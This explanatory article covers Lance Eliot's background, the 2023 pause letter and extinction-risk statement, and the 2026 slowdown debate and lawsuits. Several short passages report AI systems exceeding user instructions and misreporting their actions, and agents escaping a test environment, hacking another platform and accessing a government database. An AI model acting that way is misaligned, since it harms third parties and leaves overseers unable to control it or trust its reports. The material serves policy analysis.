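# Lance Eliot on the 2023 AI pause letter and the extinction-risk statement

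## Who Lance Eliot is, and what can be known of his columns

Lance Eliot is an AI consultant who writes about artificial intelligence and the law, most prominently in a column for Forbes. His Forbes columns on two public warnings of 2023 were not available for this reference, and their titles and dates are unknown. The first warning was an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The second was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety about the risk of human extinction. Eliot's views on the two documents are not reported here because searches found no other source that states them, and no independent reporting or scholarship that discusses the columns. His career, his earlier writing on AI, and the debate that followed the two warnings are better documented.

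### Background to the two warnings

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after launching the chatbot ChatGPT. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The pause letter, dated eight days later on 22 March, proposed a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

The letter asked developers to halt training runs, the computations that produce a model from data. A developer starts with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, feeds it text, compares its predictions with the words that follow, and changes the numbers slightly to improve the next predictions. For the largest models, this occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Afterwards the developer stops changing the numbers, and answering a user's question takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took.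 The proposed halt would therefore have left finished models such as GPT-4 available to users and delayed their successors.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if it killed no one. The loss has to be permanent, so a war that killed millions would not count if civilisation recovered. The May 2023 statement mentions only extinction, a narrower idea.

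The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, mainly advanced AI but also biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its founders in 2014 were the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the DeepMind researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. Its research grants began in 2015 with $10 million from Elon Musk. Before 2023, the institute had already circulated an open letter on AI safety in 2015 and drafted another on autonomous weapons in 2018.

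The Center for AI Safety is a separate, younger nonprofit in San Francisco that does technical research on AI safety and supports other researchers in the field. People often conflate the two organisations' documents. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, treats both as "the Pause letters", although the Center for AI Safety's sentence includes no call for a pause. The difference matters when working out what a commentator thought, because someone can accept that AI could cause extinction and still consider a six-month halt useless.

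### Career and publications

Nearly everything on record about Eliot's career comes from his own author biographies. According to his National Law Review biography, he advises law firms about AI through his company, Techbrium Inc., and was earlier a technology executive, a venture capitalist and a partner in a major consulting firm. The New Law Journal lists him as Techbrium's Chief AI Scientist, while the directory Thinkers360 lists him as its founder and chief executive. Both titles could be accurate.

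The biographies also say that he was a professor at the University of Southern California, where he headed an AI laboratory, and that he has been a fellow of CodeX, the legal informatics centre at Stanford Law School. No page from either university turned up to confirm this. The Stanford post may also have ended. The New Law Journal describes the post in the present tense, but the National Law Review, in a biography with a 2025 copyright line, says he "recently served" as a fellow. The fellowship fits his research, since most of his academic papers are about computational law, the branch of legal informatics that tries to mechanise legal analysis, and Stanford Law School's *CodeX Projects* includes work in that field.

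The only figure for Eliot's Forbes readership, more than 8.1 million views, also comes from his National Law Review biography. It is a running total for the whole column with no breakdown by article, so it doesn't show how many people read what he wrote about the events of 2023.

At least two of his earlier Forbes pieces can be dated from the reference list of *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020). They are a December 2019 explanation of the top levels of self-driving and an April 2020 report on a legal technology conference. The list also includes four of his books, on trustworthy AI, driverless cars, legal technology and AI legal reasoning.

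He has also written for the legal press, sometimes skeptically. In *Straight talk on the law as code*, a piece for the Daily Journal, Eliot (2021) discussed the proposal to convert statutes into computer programs. He wrote that this seems easy, but that the indeterminate meaning of legal language makes it a nearly unsolvable puzzle. An example appears in his earlier paper *AI and Legal Argumentation* (Eliot, 2020), which reproduces some of the paired maxims of interpretation collected by the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. Under one maxim, a statute cannot go beyond its text. Under the opposing maxim, a court may go beyond the text to achieve the statute's purpose. Lawyers use both, so a programmer who had to choose one would be deciding some cases in advance.

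### The levels of AI legal reasoning

Eliot's 2020 framework paper is his most systematic account on record of how far AI might go. He argued that without an agreed scale, vendors of legal software could make misleading and sometimes plainly false claims about their products, and law firms had no fair way to compare them. He wanted a scale that separated automation, which helps a human lawyer, from autonomy, where software reasons about law unaided and about as well as a person versed in it.

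He took his model from the car industry. SAE International, the engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Eliot adapted that scale to law and added a superhuman level on top, which makes seven:

| Level | Name | What it covers | Eliot's view of its status in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Manual work on paper | In use |
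| 1 | Simple assistance | Word processing, spreadsheets, online documents | Widely in use |
| 2 | Advanced assistance | Searches phrased in ordinary language, machine learning that predicts cases | Some in use |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous | Knowledge-based systems and machine learning applied to legal reasoning | Mostly prototypes and research |
| 4 | Domain autonomous | Unaided reasoning within one area of law | None yet |
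| 5 | Fully autonomous | Unaided reasoning across all areas of law | None yet |
| 6 | Superhuman | Reasoning that exceeds any human's | Indeterminate |

The most important change comes at Level 4, where software goes from assisting a lawyer to being the adviser. Level 4 depends on an idea from the driving standard called the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system can work. A car may need no driver if it stays in one city in good weather. Similarly, a Level 4 legal system might handle bankruptcy unaided but be of no use in a custody dispute.

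Predicting court decisions is a good task for illustrating the levels of the scale, because lawyers do it every day when they advise clients whether to sue or settle. Eliot (2020), in *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning*, assigned a form of it to each level. At Level 0 there is no AI to grade. Level 1 uses a computer to apply simple formulas. Level 2 adds complex statistics, and Eliot placed most research and practice up to 2020 there. In one such study he reviewed, a model by Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of individual justices' votes across nearly two centuries of United States Supreme Court decisions, using only the information available before each decision.

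At Level 3, the system also handles legal concepts as symbols, sometimes combined with the statistics, so it captures some of what the elements of a case mean as well as which features tend to go with which result. Eliot considered this work experimental. A Level 4 system would predict judgments within a legal specialty, and a Level 5 system would predict them across all of law. He called Level 6 "pansophic", or all-knowing, prediction.

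The descriptions are less detailed at the higher levels. Levels 1 to 3 come with recognisable methods, but Level 5 differs from Level 4 mainly in breadth, and Level 6 is described only as superhuman, though it is hard to see what else Eliot could have put there. He speculates that, at the upper levels, court decisions might become easier to predict if courts came to rely more on AI than on human judges, provided the AI could explain its reasoning and its owners did not keep its workings secret. He offered this as a postulate for discussion and said that the shift might never happen.

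Eliot used the same seven levels in several papers in 2020. He applied them to competition law in *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence (AAI)* (2020), to the detection of opinion in legal texts in *Legal Sentiment Analysis and Opinion Mining (LSAOM)* (2020), to very specific machine-generated rules in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives* (2020), and to legal theory in *An Impact Model of AI on the Principles of Justice* (2020). In *The Next Era of American Law* (2020), he asked whether autonomous legal reasoning might open a new period in legal history or merely be one feature of it.

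It is unclear how well the scale would work as a measuring tool. Eliot conceded that he had no precise test for telling one level from the next. He relied instead on what is reasonable given the spirit of the scheme, perhaps with a standards body to judge disputed claims. He also noticed a loophole in Level 4. There is no agreed list of legal domains, so a vendor could pick a sub-specialty so narrow that autonomy within it is trivial. He wanted to keep the discussion of autonomy free of particular techniques, because techniques change, but the examples that define Levels 2 and 3 are mostly techniques, and machine learning appears in both. He did not resolve this tension. The status column predates ChatGPT by two years, so "none yet" is a judgement about 2020.

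None of this is evidence of what Eliot thought about a pause or about extinction. He called the superhuman level, Level 6, a placeholder included for completeness, and declined to say whether superhuman AI would ever exist. A system at that level would be better than people at legal reasoning, which is far from being able to endanger them. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020) uses the levels to examine the "legal singularity", a predicted time when AI systems would settle all law and remove all legal uncertainty. In Eliot's account, the framework neither supports nor denies that prediction. He also did not use it to say whether AI would replace lawyers.

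He came closest to the politics of a pause in a short passage on whether governments should write his levels into law. He wrote that doing so might make them enforceable but might also be stifling, and he cited the Collingridge dilemma, named after the researcher David Collingridge. As Eliot put it, burdens placed on an innovation too early can delay or kill it. (The other half of the dilemma is that by the time a technology's harms are clear, it may be too entrenched to control.) The passage is poor evidence of how he would receive a call to halt training runs three years later, because he was reporting a reservation about regulating a grading scheme for legal software, and he concluded that the question needed more research.

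## March 2023: the call for a six-month pause and whether it could work

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and all the key developers had to join. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. AI research in general would continue.

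During the halt, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts were to audit compliance. The signatories also wanted developers to work with policymakers on new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Their concerns ranged from propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs to the loss of control over civilisation, though they did not use the word "extinction".

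### Who signed

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. Bengio and Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

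The institute's 5 May copy of the letter lists about 110 prominent signatories, including Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, and three DeepMind researchers. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic are not on the list, which was a bad sign for a proposal that depended on them. Eliot is not on it either, but he may still have signed, since the letter had more than 27,000 signatories.

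Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, when the letter first drew wide coverage. The count had reached 27,565 by 5 May, and in September the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reported more than 30,000.

Some of the earliest signatures were false. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged on 31 March that people had maliciously added other people's names after the letter spread on social media while still under embargo. It said that it had since improved its checks and that the names at the top of the list were genuine. It did not give the same assurance for the thousands further down, so the totals are best treated as approximate.

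### What the signatories wanted

In *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, and the students spoke with 21.

Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed anyway because they thought AI development was moving too fast and expected a letter with famous names to get attention from regulators and the public. Some also hoped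 it would give developers an excuse to be cautious.

A large majority talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies, and did not share the letter's more apocalyptic worries. James Koppel, a software researcher, was an exception. He argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it.

The sample is small and self-selected, as Struckman and Kupiec admit. The institute had also approached hundreds of experts personally before publication, so the earliest signatories may differ a good deal from the thousands who came later. Still, the signature count is hard to treat as a measure of support for a pause when so many of the early expert signatories wanted something else.

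### Could a pause have worked?

To follow a pause, developers must be able to tell in advance whether a training run would break it. They cannot do this if the limit is "more powerful than GPT-4", because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. The Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power and pausing runs above some threshold. This is reasonable, since a developer has to plan and pay for the computing before starting. But the institute named no number, and OpenAI had not published how much computing GPT-4 took, so outsiders could not have set the threshold at GPT-4's level without the company's help. Training methods also improve, so developers can build more powerful systems without exceeding a fixed threshold, which might not matter much over six months but would over several years.

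Verification was a bigger gap, because the signatories demanded it without proposing a method. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, suggested one six months later in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He pointed out that few companies make the specialised chips, and that the sites that house them use megawatts of power and are detectable from space. Chip makers could also have to check who their big buyers are.

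These measures would locate data centres but would not show what their chips were doing. The proposed pause left existing models in service, and a data centre running one of them for users looks much like one training a successor in satellite images. Inspectors would need access to the machines or their records to tell the difference. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said in its September statement that the "steering wheel and brakes" for AI did not yet exist.

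Getting rivals to stop together was another problem. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies had no interest in destroying the world but did not trust one another to pause. The Future of Life Institute believed that the labs themselves would like a pause, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure to keep going. That may be right once every lab has agreed, but it leaves open who would go first.

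OpenAI might have found it easy to agree to a six-month pause. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If so, a pause would have changed little at OpenAI.

Another objection was that other countries might not join the pause. In *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, a column for the libertarian magazine Reason, Bailey (2023) argued that the Chinese government and Chinese developers were unlikely to take part, and that safe AI was more likely to come from American and European laboratories than from those under authoritarian regimes. The Future of Life Institute replied that the pause concerned only the largest training runs, that nobody wins by building a system they may be unable to control, and that six months was too short for others to catch up. Tegmark later told Albergotti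 that China had restrained its technology companies more than the United States had, because the Communist Party feared that a company might build something able to overthrow it. The argument that others could not catch up in six months is probably the best of these replies, but it applies only to a short pause.

A short pause was hard to defend on other grounds. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI to work on AI safety, asked the signatories four questions, including why they had chosen six months rather than six weeks or six years. The Future of Life Institute conceded that the safety protocols and new regulation would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would direct political will toward producing them.

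If the labs resumed after six months, most of the safeguards would not yet exist. But waiting for them would mean a longer pause, and the institute could no longer answer Bailey by saying that six months was too short to catch up.

Aaronson did hear one explanation that accounted for the six-month length. A colleague had signed the letter because academics kept writing papers on the safety of one model, and OpenAI would release the next a few months later. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences. But giving outside researchers time to finish studying GPT-4 before its successor arrived is a sensible aim, and a six-month pause could have helped achieve it.

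Aaronson also asked when anyone would know that it was safe to resume, and why the same caution would not justify pausing forever. The institute's FAQs contain no direct answer. The signatories wanted protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and cited the OECD's AI principles as precedent in a footnote. Those principles require that a system pose no unreasonable safety risk, a much weaker standard. Under such a standard, a regulator can approve a car with a small, known risk of brake failure. The letter's standard would require developers to remove every reasonable doubt about systems that, according to the signatories, not even their creators could understand.

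Bailey similarly complained that the signatories were demanding nearly perfect foresight, even though people learn to use new technologies through trial and error. He thought a moratorium would delay large benefits for a doubtful gain in safety. The Future of Life Institute pointed to recombinant DNA research as a precedent for a pause. Scientists halted experiments in the 1970s, then met at Asilomar in 1975, where they prohibited some experiments and wrote rules for others, and biotechnology went on to make huge progress. Asilomar is a fair precedent for the claim that researchers can stop and start again. But those researchers were mostly academics with no product to sell, and they could sort experiments by how dangerous they looked, while nobody in 2023 had a comparable way to sort training runs.

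The Future of Life Institute was more explicit about restarting in its next big appeal, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Both conditions are vague, and people would argue about whether the world had met them, but they at least describe what would end the ban.

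In his other two questions, about consistency, Aaronson asked whether the signatories would have paused the printing press and how people who had ridiculed GPT as unimpressive could now call it dangerous. The Future of Life Institute based its case on AI that might soon match the best humans at almost any task, which would set AI apart from a printing press. It told readers who thought this was hype that they could still worry about criminals misusing the systems and about consumers being misled. But the printing press question applies to those worries too, since criminals and propagandists can misuse any medium.

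### A longer halt, or a conditional one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent two decades warning about superhuman AI, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for TIME on 29 March 2023, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. He expected that if anyone built such a system under present conditions, it would kill everyone on Earth.

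He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would track all sales of GPUs, the chips used for training, and cap the computing power allowed in a run, lowering the cap as training methods improved. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

This plan fills some of the gaps in the letter. The falling cap deals with the outdated threshold, and there is no six-month deadline to explain. At least in Aaronson's summary of Yudkowsky's position, developers may also resume once they understand their systems well enough to explain mathematically why those systems will do nothing bad. The plan requires a coalition of countries prepared to risk nuclear retaliation, and Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt it.

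Whether the plan is worth those drawbacks depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks extinction is. Aaronson considered Yudkowsky's view consistent but saw too many gaps in the story of how training GPT-5 would lead to everyone's death. He could just as easily imagine GPT-5 helping to save the world.

In a November 2023 Marketplace interview, *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed narrower pauses that would begin only when a model failed specific tests. To test whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources, for example, testers would split that ability into smaller tasks, such as creating a bitcoin wallet or solving a Captcha, and see how well the model did on each. If the results were alarming, the developer would stop until it could show that the model was safe, and other developers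 with similar models would stop too. There could be many such pauses, each lasting as long as necessary. An outside auditor serving several companies could write the duty to pause into its contracts, though Schuett wanted government enforcement eventually.

His scheme handles the threshold, the length and the restart better than the letter did, because it bases all three on evidence about a particular model. It also requires good tests, and Schuett said they were not good enough yet. Only a few dozen people could run them, and they did not cover every dangerous ability. He also named antitrust law as an obstacle, since competing labs that signed an agreement to pause would probably be breaking it.

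### What followed

Neither the pause nor the government moratorium happened. Tegmark told Albergotti in September 2023 that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Early signatories had told Struckman and Kupiec much the same in the spring, which makes it less likely that he was just excusing the proposal's failure.

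By that measure the letter did better. In its six-month statement, the Future of Life Institute credited it with starting the global conversation about AI risk, and pointed to a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. It is unclear how much of this was due to the letter, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also alarming politicians. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained in the same statement that there had been a lot of talk and no new laws.

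### The slowdown debate of 2026

The idea of a joint slowdown returned in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI firms to slow development. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, his call came a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, while Amodei, Altman and Hassabis were the laboratory heads missing from its list of prominent names.

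Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs call the slowdown an illegal agreement among competitors and say it would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. As evidence of coordination, they cite the public statements of 12 September and a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs described the pressure not to slow down alone.

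A court may reject these allegations. If it accepted them, the voluntary pause that the 2023 signatories wanted would also be legally vulnerable, because they had asked for a public commitment that included all the key developers. Their fallback, government intervention, would be safer, since the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had suggested a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought the companies didn't need to wait for one. But President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, so the route with the least legal risk had little political support.

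Meanwhile, OpenAI slowed down on its own. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The release had been due in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

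This was a much smaller step than the 2023 letter proposed. OpenAI held back a model it had already trained, whereas the signatories wanted labs not to train more powerful models. OpenAI's step resembled only the first half of Schuett's scheme, in which a developer stops after bad test results and its rivals stop too. OpenAI had come closer to the letter's request two days earlier, when Fortune reported that it was pausing training for a second time because its AI agents had again escaped a secure test environment. But that was also one company's decision, and competitors were free to continue.

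## May 2023: the one-sentence statement on extinction risk

The extinction statement came out on 30 May 2023, about ten weeks after the pause letter. Its signatories agreed, in 22 words, that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

### What the sentence commits a signatory to

The signatories asked for the risk to be mitigated, or reduced, but not removed, so they demanded much less than the pause letter's standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Safety tests, a licensing law, a treaty and a permanent ban on large training runs would all count as mitigation. A company could even argue that building advanced AI quickly counts, if it believes that less careful rivals would otherwise build it first.

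A signatory has to accept that the risk is real and large enough to be worth some effort. The statement gives no probability, so it leaves open how large the risk is. Eliezer Yudkowsky signed it, and so did Scott Aaronson, who doubted Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction.

"Global priority" is vaguer. The problem has to matter to more than one country, but "a" priority has no set rank or budget, and the phrase doesn't commit any government, company or international body to a particular action. "Alongside" could mean that AI deserves as much effort as nuclear war, or merely that it belongs on the same list. The Center for AI Safety preferred the stronger meaning in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where the headline puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War" and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, calls for "the same level of effort". The statement that people signed contains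 neither phrase.

The comparison with nuclear war also bothered some of the people most worried about AI. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, so they thought the statement blurred the difference between a terrible disaster and extinction.

The sentence does not specify how AI might cause extinction, when, or what anyone should do about it. The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept it short because, according to the introduction to its *Statement on AI Risk*, people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct text might get them talking. The Center also wanted to create common knowledge, which exists when people share a view, know that others share it, and know that the others know this too. For example, a professor who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but has less reason to fear this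 once eminent colleagues have signed.

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because it could attract broader agreement than a long letter, where every extra line gives somebody a reason to refuse. Moshe Vardi, who had signed the pause letter while disagreeing with almost all of it, also signed the one-sentence statement.

### Who signed

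Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio head the list of signatories. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning, the method behind systems like GPT-4. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the three laboratory heads who were not among the pause letter's prominent signatories, signed this statement. Other early signatories included Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, AI professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The Center's release gave no total, but DigitalRosh's *Statement on AI Risk* puts the number at more than 350.

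The Center verified signatories by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false signatures that embarrassed the Future of Life Institute in March. It sorts most signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", but the first group includes a director of marketing science at Meta. Martin Hellman, one of the three Turing Award winners in the press release, won for cryptography rather than AI.

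The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Meta's leaders did not sign. Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign either, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. Two Meta employees do appear, though, on a longer list that the Center displayed in October 2024. Lance Eliot is not on that list, but it may be incomplete, and his absence would be poor evidence of his views in any case.

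### Comparing the two lists

The overlap between the two documents is large. Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, three founders of the institute behind the pause letter, signed the extinction statement as well. So did Stuart Russell and Emad Mostaque. Steve Wozniak, Yuval Noah Harari and Gary Marcus are on the pause letter but not on the Center's list. The most informative cases are people whose views on the letter or on the risk are also on record:

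| Person | Pause letter | Extinction statement | View on record in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshe Vardi | Signed | Signed | Disagreed with almost every line of the letter |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Not listed | AI could lead to "civilization destruction" |
| Bill Gates | Did not sign | Signed | Asking one group to pause would not solve the problem |
| Sam Altman | Not listed | Signed | The letter lacked technical detail about where to pause |
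| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Did not sign | Signed | The letter asked for far too little |

Gates, Altman and Yudkowsky all rejected the letter's proposal, for different reasons, but all accepted the statement. This would make sense if people in 2023 disagreed more about remedies than about whether the risk existed. The wording also contributed, because the statement proposed no remedy for them to disagree about.

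A signature on the extinction statement is fairly good evidence that someone accepted the claim, since the text offered no other reason to sign. Signatures on the pause letter are harder to interpret because its early signatories had mixed motives. The Future of Life Institute collected far more names for the pause letter, 31,810 by August 2026, but the Center was trying to show that recognised experts were worried, which a few hundred well-chosen names could do.

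Readers cannot tell from either list how likely a signatory thought extinction was, or whether they signed out of conviction, loyalty to colleagues or commercial interest. They can infer even less from a missing name. Musk was warning about the destruction of civilisation six weeks before the extinction statement appeared, so his absence is not a sensible reason to conclude that he thought AI was safe. He may have disliked the other signatories or the wording, or never have been asked.

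### Reception and objections

Governments responded quickly to the statement. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wrote that his government was looking at it very carefully. The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, said that the risks of AI had to be mitigated before its opportunities could be seized. The statement proposed no particular measures, and neither of them promised any.

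Critics complained that the signatories had not said how extinction would happen. The defence is that people can agree about a danger while disagreeing about how it would come about, and that the Center wanted to start a discussion. The omission is reasonable in a public appeal but unhelpful to a government deciding what to do. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help if the main danger is a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, but it would do little about a system that escaped its developer's control and attacked computer networks.

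Some skeptics added that predictions about AI had often failed, usually citing self-driving cars. That example is now a poor one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who do not believe in an all-powerful superintelligence, describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. Missed deadlines were a reason to distrust forecasts of when AI would become dangerous, but a weak reason to think it never would.

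Others, including Human Rights Watch, objected that speculation about the future distracted from harms AI was already causing. Hendrycks replied that bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation were all urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once. In the press release he also called for action on present harms, although the signed statement does not mention them.

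Hendrycks is right that the two concerns are compatible in principle. The critics argued that attention is limited, so a minister who spends a month on extinction has a month less for biased hiring software. It is hard to establish how much this happened after May 2023. By 2026, though, the same lawsuits covered both concerns. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes suits in which eight states accuse OpenAI of letting ChatGPT coach teenagers and others to harm themselves or other people. The states also want a court to bar the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

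The objection about motive was aimed mainly at the company leaders. Warning that a product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which is good publicity. Leaders might also have wanted regulatory capture, where an industry gets rules that suit its established firms. An expensive licence for training large models, for example, would burden OpenAI much less than a start-up. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the AI industry, complained that the people promoting these fears had themselves put billions of dollars into AI companies. She and the philosopher Émile Torres also suspected that the motive was partly ideological, based on futurist beliefs about transcending human limits and colonising space.

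These suspicions are somewhat plausible for executives, who had obvious interests at stake, but much less so for the many academics who signed, or for Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner with no evident stake in AI companies or space colonies. Altman also did not invent the warning for the occasion, though he may have found it useful in 2023. In February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. If executives hoped for federal rules that would shut out competitors, they had not got them by late 2026, when the Trump administration was still declining to regulate AI on a large scale.

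### The warnings in court

The warnings later became a legal problem. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices, and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems.

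The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) bases much of its case on the words of the defendants' own leaders. It quotes Altman's 2015 post, Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and quotes Mark Zuckerberg, whose company's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement, on making sure that superintelligence "serves rather than endangers us".

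These quotations are good evidence that the companies knew of a possible danger, but weaker evidence of how big it is. Amodei's 25% is a personal judgement with no published calculation behind it in the complaint, and "really, really badly" could cover outcomes well short of extinction. Some of the other remarks are more than ten years old. The plaintiffs also cite Anthropic's securities filing of 10 November, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Companies are careful in such filings partly because disclosing a risk helps protect them from investors who later lose money.

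The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs cite incidents as well as statements. They say that hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI in July 2026, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not notice for days. They also list later incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. None of these incidents came close to threatening humanity, but they supply part of what the 2023 sentence left out, because they show AI systems acting outside their developers' control and breaking into other people's computers.

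Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had agreed in 2023 that reducing extinction risk should be a priority, but one can believe that without believing that a court should halt development. The plaintiffs also have to argue that the companies cannot realistically prevent the harm while development continues. They do so by saying that the developers do not fully understand their systems and have no reliable way to control them. The companies have most reason to contest this claim, though Swenson reported no immediate response from any of them.

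Florida made a narrower request in September, when it asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal. OpenAI responded that it wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". A critic could call that an attempt at regulatory capture, but any firm that feared being the only one held back would also say it.

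The Center for AI Safety wanted to make it easier to talk about extreme risks, but the November suit may lead executives to talk less if they see their remarks quoted against them in court. With the September antitrust suit as well, an executive with a cautious lawyer would now have reasons to avoid both warning about AI and proposing that everyone slow down.

### Resilience as an alternative

Two days before the nonprofits sued, Kapoor and colleagues announced a new research organisation, STABL, and set out a different response to advanced AI. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and the pace at which organisations change. The three researchers argue that many AI chief executives take AI's power seriously but neglect the bottlenecks, and that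 some of the industry's fiercest critics do the same. In their view, these critics concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities because they too assume that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

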